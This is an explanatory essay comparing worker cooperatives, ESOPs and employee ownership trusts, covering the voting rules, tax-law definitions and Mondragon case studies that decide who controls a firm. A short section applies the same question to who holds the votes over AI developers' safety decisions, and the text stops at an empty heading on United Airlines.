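# Worker cooperatives, ESOPs and the control of AI developers' safety decisions

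## Ownership, votes and profits in a company

A worker cooperative is a firm whose worker-members elect a majority of its board of directors, with one vote each. An employee stock ownership plan (ESOP) is a US retirement plan whose trust holds company shares for employees. Both are called employee ownership, and a firm with either structure can truthfully advertise that its workers own all of it, but the two differ greatly in what workers can decide.

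Suppose a competitor offers to buy a worker cooperative and an ESOP-owned firm in the same town, each with 300 workers, and plans to close both plants and move the work elsewhere. In the cooperative, the workers elect the directors who respond to the offer and can vote them out. In the ESOP-owned firm, the board reviews the offer first and passes a serious one to the trustee, the person or institution that legally holds the shares and must use them for the employees' benefit. The trustee considers what is best for the employees as participants in a retirement plan, "not as employees", according to *Who decides whether to sell*, a guide from the nonprofit National Center for Employee Ownership. In practice, the trustee compares what the retirement accounts would be worth after a sale with what they would accumulate if the firm stayed independent, and does not consider wages. The guide adds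 that buyers very rarely acquire an ESOP company that opposes a sale, since the trustee will usually hold out for 30 to 50 percent above the latest valuation.

Lifetouch, a school photography company in Minnesota, went through a sale of this sort. Its founder transferred the whole company to its employees through an ESOP in 1978, according to Lifetouch's company history. Forty years later, the online photo company Shutterfly bought the shares from the ESOP's trust. Shutterfly announced that its board and the trustee had approved the deal. The price was $825 million, the plan had over 16,000 participants, and Shutterfly said it planned no layoffs, according to NCEO's *Lifetouch Sells to Shutterfly* (2018). Within months of completing the sale, the company decided to shut a Minnesota facility and cut 154 jobs, most of them seasonal, while another 145 workers would be offered transfers, according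 to DePass's *Lifetouch to shut its photo studios in Bloomington, cut 154 jobs* (2018). It is hard to tell how much of this the sale caused. Lifetouch had already been shrinking as photography went digital, and its workers might well have voted to sell.

An equal vote does not guarantee that a plant stays open, either. Unusually for an ESOP company, the Baltimore manufacturer Maryland Brush gave its union workers one vote each on shareholder issues, according to GEO's *Baltimore Worker-Owners Sell Their Plant*. The Baltimore Post-Examiner reported that the managers and union members voted to sell after the company lost its most profitable customer, and that the plant was to close. The workers there also lost their jobs, but they had taken part in the decision.

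### The three rights in a share

A share in an ordinary company gives its holder a vote for the board, a part of any profits the company pays out, and a claim on its net assets, meaning what it owns minus what it owes. The vote is a control right, which is a right to make or block the firm's decisions. The other two are economic rights.

In a company with 1,000 shares, $10 million of net assets and a profit this year of $2 million, someone with ten shares has 1 percent of the votes. They would get $20,000 if the company paid out the whole profit, and $100,000 if it closed down and sold everything at book value. If the business is good, a buyer will pay more than $100,000 for the ten shares, because they also entitle their owner to a share of later profits. *Why 'Fair Market Valuations' are Inappropriate for Employee-Owned Firms and Partnerships* (2025) explains that the usual formulas for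 a firm's market value amount to net assets plus the present value of expected future profits.

The three rights can be separated. Ellerman (2016), in *Worker Cooperatives as Based on First Principles*, treats them separately and also distinguishes each year's votes and profits from those of future years. In an ordinary company, the shareholders own all of these and can sell them. In the kind of cooperative he describes, the vote and the share of profits belong to whoever works there at the time, much as a vote in a town belongs to whoever lives there. A member who leaves cannot sell them, and a new worker does not have to buy them from a predecessor.

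Ellerman uses inheritance as a quick test to tell the rights apart. When a member dies, the vote and the claim on future profits end, but the money the member has built up in the firm is ordinary property, and the cooperative owes it to the estate.

### Shareholders, board and managers

In an ordinary company the shareholders elect the board, the board appoints and oversees the managers, and the managers direct the employees. Votes attach to shares, so whoever holds most of the voting shares can usually choose the board. In a private company the same people often fill several of these roles. *Employee Ownership Structures*, Kerr's guide from the Democracy at Work Institute, which promotes worker cooperatives, describes a close group of founders who own most of the stock, sit on the board and run the business. Outside investors leave daily management alone but influence large decisions, such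 as whether to sell the company or list it on a stock exchange. Employees take instructions from the managers and have no part in choosing the board that oversees those managers.

In a worker cooperative, the workers elect the board, the board oversees the managers, and the managers oversee the workers. This does not have to change much about an ordinary working day. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Types of Employee Ownership* notes that many cooperatives have a chief executive and a conventional management structure, and that firms that convert often keep their existing management practices. Some small cooperatives have no board, and all the members govern directly.

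New members typically go through a trial period, win a vote of the existing members and buy a membership share. Members divide profits by a formula usually based on hours worked. Cooperatives vary most in how they treat net assets. The Mondragon cooperatives in Spain keep an account for each member, which Ellerman compares to a savings account inside the firm. French cooperatives must put part of each year's profit into a collective reserve that the members can never divide. If the firm closes, any remaining assets go to another cooperative, a public body or a nonprofit (Mygind, 2023, *Overcoming Barriers of Employee Ownership*).

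An ESOP leaves the economic rights much closer to those of an ordinary share. The company puts shares into a trust, often by borrowing to buy out the owner and then repaying the loan from its earnings. The trust allocates shares to employees' accounts, typically by pay and length of service. When employees leave or retire, the company buys the shares back at fair market value, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Employee Stock Ownership Plans (ESOPs)* (2025). So a departing employee does get paid for expected future profits, which a departing member of a cooperative generally does not. (The 2025 paper on valuations objects to exactly this, on the ground that later employees will be the ones entitled to those profits.)

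In an ESOP, the trustee rather than the employees generally votes the shares. The company's board typically picks the trustee, who in turn appoints the board. According to Kerr, a small number of executives at the typical ESOP company choose the trustee or serve as trustee themselves, and they make up most of the board. Kerr's account comes from a rival movement, but the Department of Labor also describes the board and trustee as selecting each other.

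An employee ownership trust is a simpler arrangement in which a trust holds shares indefinitely for whoever works at the company. Employees put in no money, have no individual accounts and take nothing with them when they leave, but most such trusts distribute the profits to them while they work there. The founding documents determine who governs, and they can give employees no say at all. At Metis Construction in Seattle, whose founder sold all the shares to a trust in 2016, employee-owners elect trustees from among themselves, with one outsider added, according to NCEO's *Employee Ownership Report* (2017).

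| Form | Who votes for the board | Who gets the profits | Who has the claim on net assets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary company | Shareholders, by the share | Shareholders | Shareholders |
| Worker cooperative | Members, one vote each | Members, usually by hours worked | Members through individual accounts, a collective reserve, or both |
| Typical ESOP company | The trustee | Employees, through the shares in their accounts | Employees, paid out after they leave |
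| Employee ownership trust | Depends on the trust's documents | Mostly current employees | The trust, with no payout to leavers |

### Origins and numbers

Worker cooperatives are much older than ESOPs. Mygind writes that French cooperatives date to the 1830s and had their own support organization by 1884. In 2022 France had 2,450 standard worker cooperatives, which employed 46,000 people.

The ESOP grew out of ideas about credit more than democracy. Louis Kelso, the American lawyer who devised it, wanted workers to acquire capital the way wealthy people often do, by borrowing against what the capital will earn. Congress gave the plans a firm legal basis in the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA).

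An early test of Kelso's idea came in 1975, when the owner of South Bend Lathe, an Indiana machine-tool maker, was about to liquidate it and 500 workers stood to lose their jobs. A group that included Senator Russell Long put together an ESOP that bought the whole company on credit, according to *South Bend Lathe* by Kurland, who was Kelso's Washington counsel and worked on the deal. For five years the buyout looked like a success. Sales nearly doubled, to $24 million, according to Time's *Trouble in Workers' Paradises*. In August 1980 the workers went on strike for ten weeks, and the company became famous because the strikers were also its owners.

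The phrase is unfair to the strikers. The workers were the company's only owners, but they could not replace its managers. They could vote the shares that the plan had already paid for and allocated to them, but those were still a minority, and management controlled the votes on the rest. Kurland, who had his own work to defend, puts much of the blame on the steelworkers' union, which had declined to bargain over voting rights when the plan was set up and again during the strike. He does not dispute that management controlled most of the votes.

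ESOPs have since become far more common than cooperatives in the United States. NCEO's *Employee Ownership by the Numbers* (2026) counts 6,609 plans at 6,411 companies in 2023, the latest year with data, covering 15.1 million people, of whom about 11 million were still working at the companies. PLANSPONSOR's *ESOPs Gained More than 1M Participants in a Decade, per DOL* reports the Labor Department's own figure as 6,525 plans; NCEO uses a slightly wider definition. More than 12 million of the 15.1 million people belong to plans at publicly traded companies, where employer stock makes up only about 9 percent of plan assets, so most of them have a retirement account with some company shares in it. At privately held companies, where employer stock makes up about two thirds of plan assets, ESOPs cover 2.1 million current employees.

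The best count of cooperatives is in *State of the Sector of Worker Cooperatives and Democratic Workplaces* (2025), by the Democracy at Work Institute and the U.S. Federation of Worker Cooperatives. It identifies 820 firms with about 13,520 workers and estimates that the true totals are nearer 1,300 firms and 16,000 workers. Even by the higher estimate, private-company ESOPs have well over a hundred current employees for every cooperative worker. The cooperative figures are also somewhat high because they include "democratic workplaces" that involve employees in decisions but are not cooperatives. These workplaces made up 15 percent of the 242 firms that answered the survey.

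The number of identified firms has more than doubled from 323 in 2014. Most are tiny, with a median of eight workers, but a few very large cooperatives, especially drivers' cooperatives, account for much of the recent growth in the workforce. Employee ownership trusts are rarer still. The first in the United States dates from 2014, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *US Department of Labor report to Congress shows continued growth*. NCEO's *New DOL Report on Its Employee Ownership Initiative* puts the total at fewer than 100.

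### AI developers and safety decisions

Many more Americans hold a stake in their employer more directly. An estimated 14 million take part in plans that grant them stock options or restricted stock or let them buy shares, according to *Employee Ownership and ESOPs* (2025), a research brief from Rutgers University. Companies that build advanced AI often pay their staff partly in this way. Employees of such a company may together hold very valuable equity and still have little power over the company. An option carries no vote until its holder uses it to buy a share, and even then founders and investors may easily outvote the staff.

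Who holds the votes at these companies matters because their directors and managers make safety decisions, which are decisions to train, release, restrict, delay or halt an AI model because of the harm it might do. Suppose that tests before a launch suggest a new model could help an amateur break into hospital computer systems. If the developer responded by delaying the launch, offering the model only to customers it had vetted, or abandoning the model, it would be making a safety decision. Delaying the launch because the servers were not ready would not count as a safety decision.

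Some of the employees in this example know more about the danger than anyone outside the company. They may also have a lot of money that depends on the launch, and could lose some of it if the launch is delayed. Workers have the most to lose when a buyer closes a plant, but here the hospitals' patients do, and they neither work for the developer nor own any of it. Even if the staff elected the board, the patients would have no vote, and their safety would depend on how much weight the staff gave it.

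## The test for a worker cooperative

A company meets the control-rights test if its workers, voting as workers and with equal votes, elect a majority of the board. Workers can own most of a company's shares while someone else chooses the directors. Even if staff vote their own shares, owning 60 percent of the stock is not enough alone, because they vote as shareholders. An engineer with 50,000 shares has a hundred times as many votes as a receptionist with 500, and either can sell the shares, along with the votes, without changing jobs.

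Two American legal definitions come close to this test. Both require the members to elect most of the board with one vote each, but a firm can satisfy either even if most of its workers have no vote.

### The 2015 definition

*Worker Cooperative Definition* (2015) is a short text with notes on the purpose of each clause. The enterprise must be a business, which rules out nonprofits and volunteer groups, and must have one or more classes of members. A grocery could have both workers and customers as members and still qualify, as long as the workers keep control.

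Membership must be open to any worker who is willing to accept its responsibilities and meets the firm's criteria. The firm may require a minimum period of work, minimum hours, a buy-in payment or a vote of the current members. It may not discriminate by gender, race, religion or politics, or design the criteria to reserve membership for a select few, such as founders or executives. "Worker" here means anyone who regularly works for the firm for pay, including independent contractors but not volunteers or former employees.

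Under the rule on profits, more than half of the earnings that the firm allocates must go to worker-members in proportion to their "patronage", which in a worker cooperative means the labor they contribute. The firm can measure patronage by hours, wages, seniority or the number of jobs a member has created, but never by money invested. If it uses hours, a member who worked 2,000 hours in the year gets twice as much as one who worked 1,000. The firm may also allocate nothing and keep all its earnings in a collective account.

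Two conditions deal with control. Worker-members must hold a controlling interest, meaning more than 50 percent of the combined voting power of all classes of stock, and they must elect a majority of the board with one vote each. The board requirement adds to the first condition because holding most of the votes is usually, but not always, enough to choose the directors. According to the notes, an executive appoints most of the board in some corporations.

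Suppose workers hold 60 percent of the voting stock in a company whose charter lets the founder fill four of the seven board seats. If the workers vote together, they win any shareholder vote, but the founder's four directors still hire the managers, approve the budget and largely decide what shareholders vote on. The company fails the test for a worker cooperative because its workers can't choose most of the board. An ESOP that owns every share of a company usually fails too, because a trustee casts most of the votes.

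The reverse arrangement also limits workers' control. If workers elect four of seven directors but hold only 40 percent of the voting stock, the other shareholders could outvote them on a merger or a change to the charter. So the definition needs both conditions. Even a firm that meets both may give another class of members, such as investors, a veto over certain decisions.

The last condition is that the worker-members, or the board they mostly elect, decide the return on capital. The definition sets no limit on what an investor can earn, because cooperatives raise outside money in many ways and, according to the notes, prescriptive rules about investors would probably exclude some genuine cooperatives. A cooperative can offer an investor 6 percent, for example, but the investor cannot use the investment to raise the rate to 12.

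### The tax-law definition

Congress wrote its definition for a narrower purpose. *Internal Revenue Code § 1042*, enacted in 1984, lets the owner of a private company postpone tax on the gain from selling shares to an ESOP or an "eligible worker-owned cooperative". The owner must put the money into securities of other US operating companies, generally within a year of the sale, and the ESOP or cooperative must own at least 30 percent of the company after the sale. The seller's tax break is the same in both cases, although ESOPs and cooperatives give workers very different powers.

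To qualify, a cooperative must come under the tax rules for cooperatives, and employees must make up more than half of its members. The members must own most of the voting stock and elect most of the board, with one vote per member.

| Condition | *Worker Cooperative Definition* | *Internal Revenue Code § 1042* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who elects most of the board | Worker-members, one vote each | All members, one vote each |
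| Which workers can join | All who meet the firm's criteria | No rule |
| Basis for dividing most allocated earnings | Labor | Patronage, capital or a mixture |
| Who decides the return on capital | Worker-members or the board | No rule |
| Minimum share of the workforce in membership | None | None |

The two definitions differ most on profits and on who votes. Under the tax rule, a member who put in $100,000 could receive ten times the profit of a colleague who put in $10,000 and worked the same hours. A firm that divided most of its earnings that way would fail the 2015 definition.

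The 2015 definition and section 1042 differ on who votes, which is easy to miss because both refer to members. Under the 2015 definition, workers alone choose most of the board. Under section 1042, they may have to choose it together with customers, suppliers or investors, who can make up almost half of the membership. Suppose a cooperative has 60 employee-members and 59 investor-members, all of whom vote for four of the seven directors. Employees are 50.4 percent of the members, so the cooperative meets the condition on employees. But 60 votes are enough to win a seat, so the investors need only one employee to vote with them to fill all four. It would be odd to call that control by workers, and the cooperative fails the control-rights test.

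The tax rule is stricter than the 2015 definition on one point. A taxi cooperative whose drivers are all independent contractors could satisfy that definition but not section 1042, because none of its members are employees.

### Sixty members among 200 workers

Suppose a firm has 200 workers, of whom 60 are members, and no outside members. The members elect four of its seven directors.

The tax rule requires more than half of the members to be employees, and this firm meets it because all 60 members are employees. The rule does not require more than half of the employees to be members. Only 30 percent of this firm's employees are members, and the other 140 may have no vote. If each seat goes to the candidate who wins a majority, 31 members, or 15.5 percent of the workforce, can fill all four seats.

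The 2015 definition sets no minimum either. Its notes suggest rules that a drafter could add, such as requiring a majority of workers to be eligible once the firm is five years old, or requiring at least a quarter of the workers to be members at any time. With 60 members, the firm would meet the second rule, which requires 50.

Any protection the 140 have comes from the open membership requirement, and it depends on why they are not members. If they are all in their first year and can join when it ends, the firm meets the requirement, although this year's voters are a minority. If they have worked there for ten years and the members keep voting against admitting them, the firm probably fails, but someone would have to show that the members meant to reserve membership for a select group. A buy-in that few workers can afford is harder to judge, because the definition explicitly allows buy-ins.

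The members also have a financial reason to keep the membership small. If the firm divides $1.2 million of profit equally among them, each gets $20,000. If all 200 workers were members, each would get $6,000.

The firm passes the control-rights test, since workers with equal votes elect most of its board. It would also pass with 190 members, but it would then be a very different place to work. Anyone applying the test should therefore also check what share of the workforce can vote.

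### A vote that nobody can sell

Ellerman's *The Democratic Firm* sets a stricter standard. After a trial period, typically six months, his "up or out" rule requires the cooperative to either accept a worker as a member or let the worker go. The only people in the firm without a vote would then be recent arrivals.

The rule follows from his view that the vote belongs to whoever works in the firm. He calls such a right personal because people hold it by filling a role. A property right requires no role, so its owner can sell it to anyone. Suppose a welder in a cooperative tries to sell her vote. Outsiders cannot hold it because they do not work there, and her fellow members already have votes and would have no use for a second. She therefore has nobody to sell to, so each member has exactly one vote.

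Ellerman also thinks that attaching each vote to a job prevents votes from concentrating in a few hands. Where people can trade votes, those who start with slightly more can use them to gain wealth and then buy more votes. He compares this to a ship with loose cargo, where a small tilt makes the cargo slide and the sliding increases the tilt.

The argument shows that nobody can trade a vote that comes with the job, but not that the vote *should* come with the job. Someone who believes that votes should go to the people whose money is at risk will see nothing wrong with selling those votes along with the investment. To justify giving workers the vote, Ellerman needs a separate argument, which is that workers are the people who take the managers' orders.

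The ban on selling stops one member from buying another's vote, but 60 members can still keep control among themselves by refusing to admit a sixty-first. The up-or-out rule is meant to prevent this, though it means dismissing people who might have preferred to keep their jobs without joining.

Ellerman's best evidence for separating votes from property is the plywood cooperatives of Oregon and Washington, many of which started after the Second World War. As in a textbook cooperative, a member had one vote however many shares he owned, and members shared profits according to their labor. But a worker had to buy a share to become a member, and that share also carried a claim on the firm's capital, so its price rose as the firm prospered. One cooperative offered shares at $95,000, with $20,000 down.

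Many new workers could not pay that, so the cooperatives hired them as ordinary employees. Retiring founders had trouble finding buyers for their shares, and sometimes the whole cooperative was sold to a conventional company to pay for their retirement. The economist Jaroslav Vanek called these cooperatives "mule firms" because they tended not to reproduce themselves for another generation.

A plywood cooperative of this kind could meet the tax-law definition and quite possibly the 2015 one. Ellerman would not count it as a democratic firm, because its workers had to buy rights that their labor should have given them. He proposes issuing a membership share with no market value and keeping members' money in individual accounts like Mondragon's. A new member then pays a standard fee, perhaps one or two thousand dollars, rather than the price of a stake in a successful business.

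### Mondragon's members and its other workers

Ellerman ranks Mondragon, a Basque group, among the best examples of worker cooperatives in the world. Mondragon is a network of cooperatives rather than a single firm. Kanpandegi (2023), in *Case Study*, counts 95 cooperatives in the network in 2021.

In an ordinary Mondragon worker cooperative, the members meet in a general assembly, with one vote each, and elect a governing council, equivalent to a board, which appoints the chief executive. A separate social council advises the governing council and carries information between members and the governing bodies. IRES's *Mondragon Cooperatives Governance Model* (2025) also describes this role at the group level. More than 650 representatives of the cooperatives meet each year in a congress that sets general guidelines for all of them.

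Mondragon's *Governance, Business Democracy* describes these elections as one person, one vote, whatever the voter's position in the company. This is accurate for members, but a large part of the workforce are not members. Ellerman says the group has more than 80,000 members, but that figure appears to count everyone who worked there. Mondragon's *Annual Report 2025* gives an average workforce of 71,415, including non-members.

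The supermarket group Eroski has about the same share of worker-members as the example of 60 members among 200 workers. In 2025, 8,336 of its more than 28,200 staff, or about 30 percent, were worker-members. Eroski also has consumer-members. A firm whose consumers and workers each elect half of the board fails the control-rights test, however many of its workers join, because the workers do not elect a majority.

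A supermarket cooperative can operate without a large non-member workforce. Consum, a Spanish supermarket cooperative outside the Mondragon group, had 23,031 staff in 2025, and 93.8 percent of them were worker-members, according to Diari València's *Consum Closes 2025 with 9.7% Revenue Increase and 122 Million Profit*.

In manufacturing, the workers without votes are mostly employed by subsidiaries. Mondragon reports that 9,708 of its 26,975 industrial workers, or 36 percent, work at plants outside Spain. These plants generally belong to conventional companies that the cooperatives own, alone or with partners. The group says it keeps its decision-making centers at the parent cooperatives, mainly in the Basque Country and neighboring Navarre. Workers at the foreign plants take orders from managers who answer, through the parent, to voters in another country, so the Basque members are in much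 the same position as shareholders.

Neither American definition mentions subsidiaries, which leaves a large gap. If the firm with 60 members moved its other 140 workers into a subsidiary, every worker in the parent would be a member. The parent could then meet both definitions, and even the up-or-out rule if it were applied to the parent alone. The 60 members would still choose the directors who controlled both companies.

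### Whether Mondragon's democracy has weakened

Critics of Mondragon argue that it has become less democratic as it has grown, because it took on so many workers without giving them votes. The 2025 figures show that the problem is large, but showing a decline would require the same ratios from earlier decades. Mondragon's defenders can reply that some subsidiaries do become cooperatives, and that some non-members stay out by choice. A foundry in Navarre, now called Fagor Ederlan Tafalla, provides evidence for both sides.

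Mondragon entities bought the foundry's parent company around 1990 and ran it as a conventional firm for almost two decades. By 2007 a Mondragon cooperative, Fagor Ederlan, owned two thirds of it. According to Kanpandegi, Fagor Ederlan was willing to invest more than 50 million euros in the plant if most of the workers became members. It offered membership to 667 permanent and interim employees, but not to the 173 temporary ones, and 351 (52.6 percent) accepted.

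Among workers under 30, 94 percent said yes, compared with 80 percent of those between 30 and 50 and only 17 percent of those over 50, many of whom expected to retire early at 60. So some non-members at Mondragon had turned down the chance to vote. If Ellerman's up-or-out rule had been applied strictly, 316 people would have lost their jobs, many of them close to retirement. Those who joined did not have an entirely free choice either. One participant recalled that the plant could either become a cooperative or have no future.

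Joining did not give the workers control, either. The foundry became a "mixed" cooperative in 2008. When Kanpandegi studied it in 2022, the worker-members had 26 percent of the votes in the assembly and five of the twelve seats on the governing council. Fagor Ederlan had 49 percent of the votes and five seats, and Mondragon's investment fund had the remaining votes and seats. The foundry therefore failed the control-rights test, although it was legally a cooperative.

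In practice the workers had more influence than their share of the votes gave them. The council nearly always acted by consensus, and one worker on it remembered only one vote in four years. Fagor Ederlan was entitled to the presidency, which carries a tie-breaking vote, but let a worker-member hold it for about a decade. In 2010, when the firm needed more capital, Fagor Ederlan let the worker-members alone decide on members' contributions. The social council represented all the workers, members or not, although it could only advise. These concessions were real, but Fagor Ederlan made them by choice, and the workers did not have enough votes to force them.

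They got those votes in March 2023. Almost 90 percent of the worker-members attended an assembly, and more than 70 percent of the votes were for turning the foundry into an ordinary worker cooperative. Fagor Ederlan and the investment fund gave up their shares and their seats. About 455 of the roughly 700 workers were members then.

This is good evidence that Mondragon can extend control to workers in a company it has bought, and that a parent cooperative will sometimes give up power it could have kept. But the change took about 33 years from the purchase. Kanpandegi presents the foundry as a success story, so other subsidiaries have probably done less well. Fagor Ederlan deliberately started with the subsidiaries nearest to home, and Tafalla is about 140 kilometers from Mondragon. It would be much harder to do the same on another continent, where Fagor Ederlan is still expanding. In 2025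 it was building up its business in the United States and China through three joint ventures.

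## What ESOP participants decide and what the trustee decides

Federal law gives every ESOP participant some say over how the trustee votes the shares in their account. In a private company, though, the law guarantees this only for a few rare events, which do not include electing directors.

Section 409(e) of the Internal Revenue Code determines which votes ESOP participants can direct. According to the text on govinfo, the US government's publications site, this depends on whether the company has a "registration-type class of securities", which roughly means shares that trade on an exchange or have a large number of holders. If it does, participants have full pass-through voting, which means they can direct the vote of the shares in their accounts on every question those shares can be voted on, normally including board elections. If it does not, they can direct the vote only on a merger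 or consolidation, a recapitalization or reclassification (two ways of reorganizing a company's shares and debts), a liquidation, a dissolution, the sale of substantially all the assets of a business, or any similar transaction the Treasury adds by regulation.

Most ESOP participants belong to plans at publicly traded companies and so have full pass-through voting. This rarely gives them much power, because the plan at a large public company usually owns only a small part of the stock. The plans that own all or most of a company are nearly all at private firms. Participants there could decide any shareholder vote that was passed through to them, but the law requires very few such votes. At most ESOP companies, the only required vote that ever comes up is on a sale of the assets, according to NCEO's *Employee Ownership FAQs*.

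### Selling the assets or selling the shares

A buyer can acquire an ESOP-owned business in two ways. It can buy the factory, contracts and brand from the company, which leaves the ESOP owning a company that holds the cash. Or it can buy the company's shares from the trust, as Shutterfly did when it bought Lifetouch. At a private company, an asset sale requires a pass-through vote, but a share sale does not, because the shares belong to the trust and the trustee decides whether to sell them.

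This is a large gap in the law, since the workers' jobs are in as much danger either way. A company can close it by writing a vote on share sales into its plan. NCEO's *ESOP Pass-Through Voting and the New DOL Guidance on Proxy Voting* suggests that one reason to do so is to give an unwanted buyer another hurdle to clear.

Requiring a vote may do little to prevent a sale. NCEO reports that when employees of private companies have voted on offers, they have virtually always approved them. But they have only voted on offers that the board and the trustee already thought worth accepting. Nobody knows how they would have voted on the rest, so the record doesn't show that they would approve any offer at a good price.

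### How the board and the trustee choose each other

The trustee of a private company's plan votes the shares on everything else, including the election of directors, unless the company has chosen to give participants more voting rights than the law requires. In an older NCEO survey, the board selected the trustee at 71 percent of companies, senior management did at 18 percent, and a committee that runs the plan did at 11 percent. So when the plan owns the whole company, the board usually chooses the trustee who elects its members.

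A trustee could break this loop by voting for somebody else, but trustees seldom do. *ESOPs and Corporate Governance* (Becker, Ippensen and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2025 survey in which 19 percent of trustees were fully "directed", meaning they follow another party's instructions, generally the plan committee's. Another 25 percent took direction on everything except valuation. The remaining 56 percent presumably make their own decisions, yet fully independent trustees almost always vote as the board recommends, most commonly on new directors. So at a typical ESOP company the sitting directors in effect choose their own successors. In the survey, 84 percent of companies have at least one director with no other tie to the company, which may well improve the board's judgment but does not make the board answerable to the workforce.

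Some companies let participants elect directors, but most of those surveyed in 2009 did not. The survey, in NCEO's *ESOP Company Boards Moving Toward Independent Directors*, found that 29 percent of companies passed full voting rights through to participants and that participants voted for some or all directors at 17 percent. The two figures are hard to reconcile, since full voting rights would normally include electing directors.

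### What the trustee must consider

A trustee ignores wages when judging an offer because its duty is to protect participants' retirement benefits. The Labor Department's rule, which NCEO quotes, forbids a trustee to put any non-financial goal ahead of those benefits.

Suppose an offer would make a machinist's account worth $36,000 more than if the company stayed independent, but the buyer will close her plant and she will lose a year's wages of $60,000. The trustee does its job properly by counting only the gain to her account, even though the sale leaves her $24,000 worse off overall.

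There is a good reason for the rule. If trustees could weigh jobs against savings, managers who wanted to keep their own jobs could ask a friendly trustee to reject a generous offer for the company by claiming to protect the workforce, at the expense of the workers' retirement accounts. The drawback is that nobody at the trust represents the workers' interest in their wages, or the people the company has not hired yet. Ellerman and Gonza, in *A Critical Analysis of Different Forms of Employee Ownership*, think the trustee should have to consider future employees as well as current ones, which would make it harder to justify selling the company.

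Directors have more freedom than trustees in dealing with potential buyers. Becker and colleagues explain that a board can consider a broader range of issues and can discourage unwanted buyers. For instance, it can insist that an offer be well financed and far above the current valuation, and make the buyer pay the costs of investigating it.

### A merger vote under three rules

Even on a merger, where participants must have a vote, they may not decide the outcome, because Section 409(e) lets them direct only the shares allocated to their accounts. When an ESOP borrows to buy a company, the trust holds the new shares unallocated and moves them into employees' accounts as the company repays the loan. The trustee votes the unallocated shares, unless the company's rules require it to copy the participants' votes.

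Suppose an ESOP borrowed to buy all 1,000,000 shares of a private company and is repaying the loan in ten equal annual installments. After two years, 200,000 shares are in employees' accounts. The board then proposes a merger, which needs a simple majority. Participants with 70 percent of the allocated shares oppose it and the rest support it, so the trustee must vote 140,000 shares against the merger and 60,000 for it. The trustee thinks the price is good and votes all 800,000 unallocated shares in favor. The merger passes with 860,000 votes, or 86 percent.

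At this stage even a unanimous workforce would lose to the trustee, by 800,000 shares to 200,000. Participants can't outvote the trustee until more than half the shares are in their accounts, which takes over five years under this loan. If only 70 percent of them object, the plan must have allocated more than 71.4 percent of the shares for them to win, because 70 percent of 71.4 percent is about half. The strikers at South Bend Lathe also couldn't outvote the trustee in 1980.

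Under mirrored voting, the trustee votes the unallocated shares in the same proportions as participants vote the allocated ones. If participants vote 70 percent of the allocated shares against the merger, 70 percent of all the shares count against it, and it fails by 700,000 to 300,000.

Under mirrored voting, participants with more shares still have more votes, and ESOPs typically allocate shares by pay and length of service. Suppose the plan has 100 participants, and the 140,000 shares against the merger belong to 30 managers and long-serving workers. The other 70 participants, mostly newer and lower paid, own a total of 60,000 shares and all want the merger. Section 409(e) allows a private company's plan to give each participant one vote on the listed matters instead. The trustee then votes all of the plan's shares in proportion to the participants' votes, and the merger passes with 70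 percent.

| Voting rule | Shares for | Shares against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustee votes unallocated shares for the merger | 860,000 | 140,000 | Passes |
| Trustee mirrors the allocated shares | 300,000 | 700,000 | Fails |
| One vote per participant, 30 of 100 opposed | 700,000 | 300,000 | Passes |

The merger passes under both the first rule and the last. Under the first, the trustee overrides most of the allocated shares, while under the last, which gives each participant one vote, the trustee follows the majority of participants. If 60 of the 100 participants had opposed the merger, it would have failed under the last rule by 600,000 to 400,000.

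### Democratic ESOPs and the instructed trustee

A company can extend the one-vote rule to all shareholder questions, including board elections, which Kerr calls a democratic ESOP. The trust documents require employees to vote on each question, with one vote each, and require the trustee to vote every share in the plan according to the result. If the plan holds enough shares, the workers elect a majority of the directors with equal votes, as in a worker cooperative, and the company keeps the tax advantages of an ESOP. The drafter must define "participant" carefully, since people who have left the company may still have shares in their accounts.

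The arrangement fits private companies best, because section 409(e) allows the one-vote option only under its private-company rule. A company with registered shares must let participants direct the vote of the shares in their own accounts.

Its weakness is that the trustee may face conflicting duties. Suppose a buyer offers twice the appraised value of the company and plans to close it, and the workers vote 80 to 20 against selling. Accepting the offer would violate the trust documents, but if the trustee refuses it, the 20 who wanted the money for their retirement may sue. ERISA, the federal pension law, requires trustees to follow a plan's directions if they are "proper" and not contrary to the law, which leaves open whether turning down a very good price can be proper.

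The closest court guidance comes from *Summers v. State Street Bank & Trust Company*, a case about United Airlines. Judge Posner (2006) reasoned that an imprudent direction cannot be a proper one, so a directed trustee can disobey a direction that is plainly imprudent. But the direction in that case was a committee's instruction to keep holding a falling stock, not a vote by employees. NCEO describes the trustee's power to override participants on an offer for their shares as one of the most ambiguous areas of ESOP law, and knows of no litigation over it at a private company.

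The conflict probably doesn't matter for most votes, because it would be hard to prove that electing one competent director rather than another had damaged anyone's retirement savings. It matters when workers want to give up money to keep their jobs, which is also when they would most want their votes to count.

Ellerman and Gonza would get rid of the trustee. They object that a trust treats employees like children who never grow old enough to manage their inheritance. In the "Co-op ESOP" that their institute in Slovenia has developed, an employee cooperative holds the shares, its members elect its board with one vote each, and that board decides how to vote the shares. Workers would control the company once their cooperative owned enough of it to choose most of the company's directors. Ellerman and Gonza are not neutral, since they designed the model, but it avoids the conflict between a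 trustee's instructions and its duties under ERISA.

### What an employee ownership trust can do differently

An employee ownership trust also has a trustee, but it has no retirement accounts to protect, so its founder can tell the trustee to put secure jobs or the company's independence ahead of the sale price. The founder can also let the workers choose the trustees, as at Metis Construction. In Britain, where these trusts are much more common, the documents may list company actions that need the trustee's consent, and employee councils may elect workers as directors of the company that acts as trustee, according to BDO's *Governance in Employee-Owned Companies in the U.S. and the UK*.

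Many American trusts, though, use the same loop as an ESOP, in which the board and the trustee appoint each other, and section 409(e) does not require them to let employees vote on a merger. (A trust can also appoint directors without holding a company for its employees, as one does at the AI developer Anthropic.)

A trust does not always remove the temptation to sell, either. While a British trust is paying off the former owner, employees receive little or no profit, and they have no accounts that would repay them later. If the trust then sells the company, whoever works there at the time shares the proceeds. Ellerman and Gonza argue that this encourages the first generation of workers to push for a sale as they near retirement. Managers may also push for one, because they can hold stock options outside the trust. An American founder can weaken the employees' motive by directing that the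 proceeds of any sale go to charity.

### United Airlines

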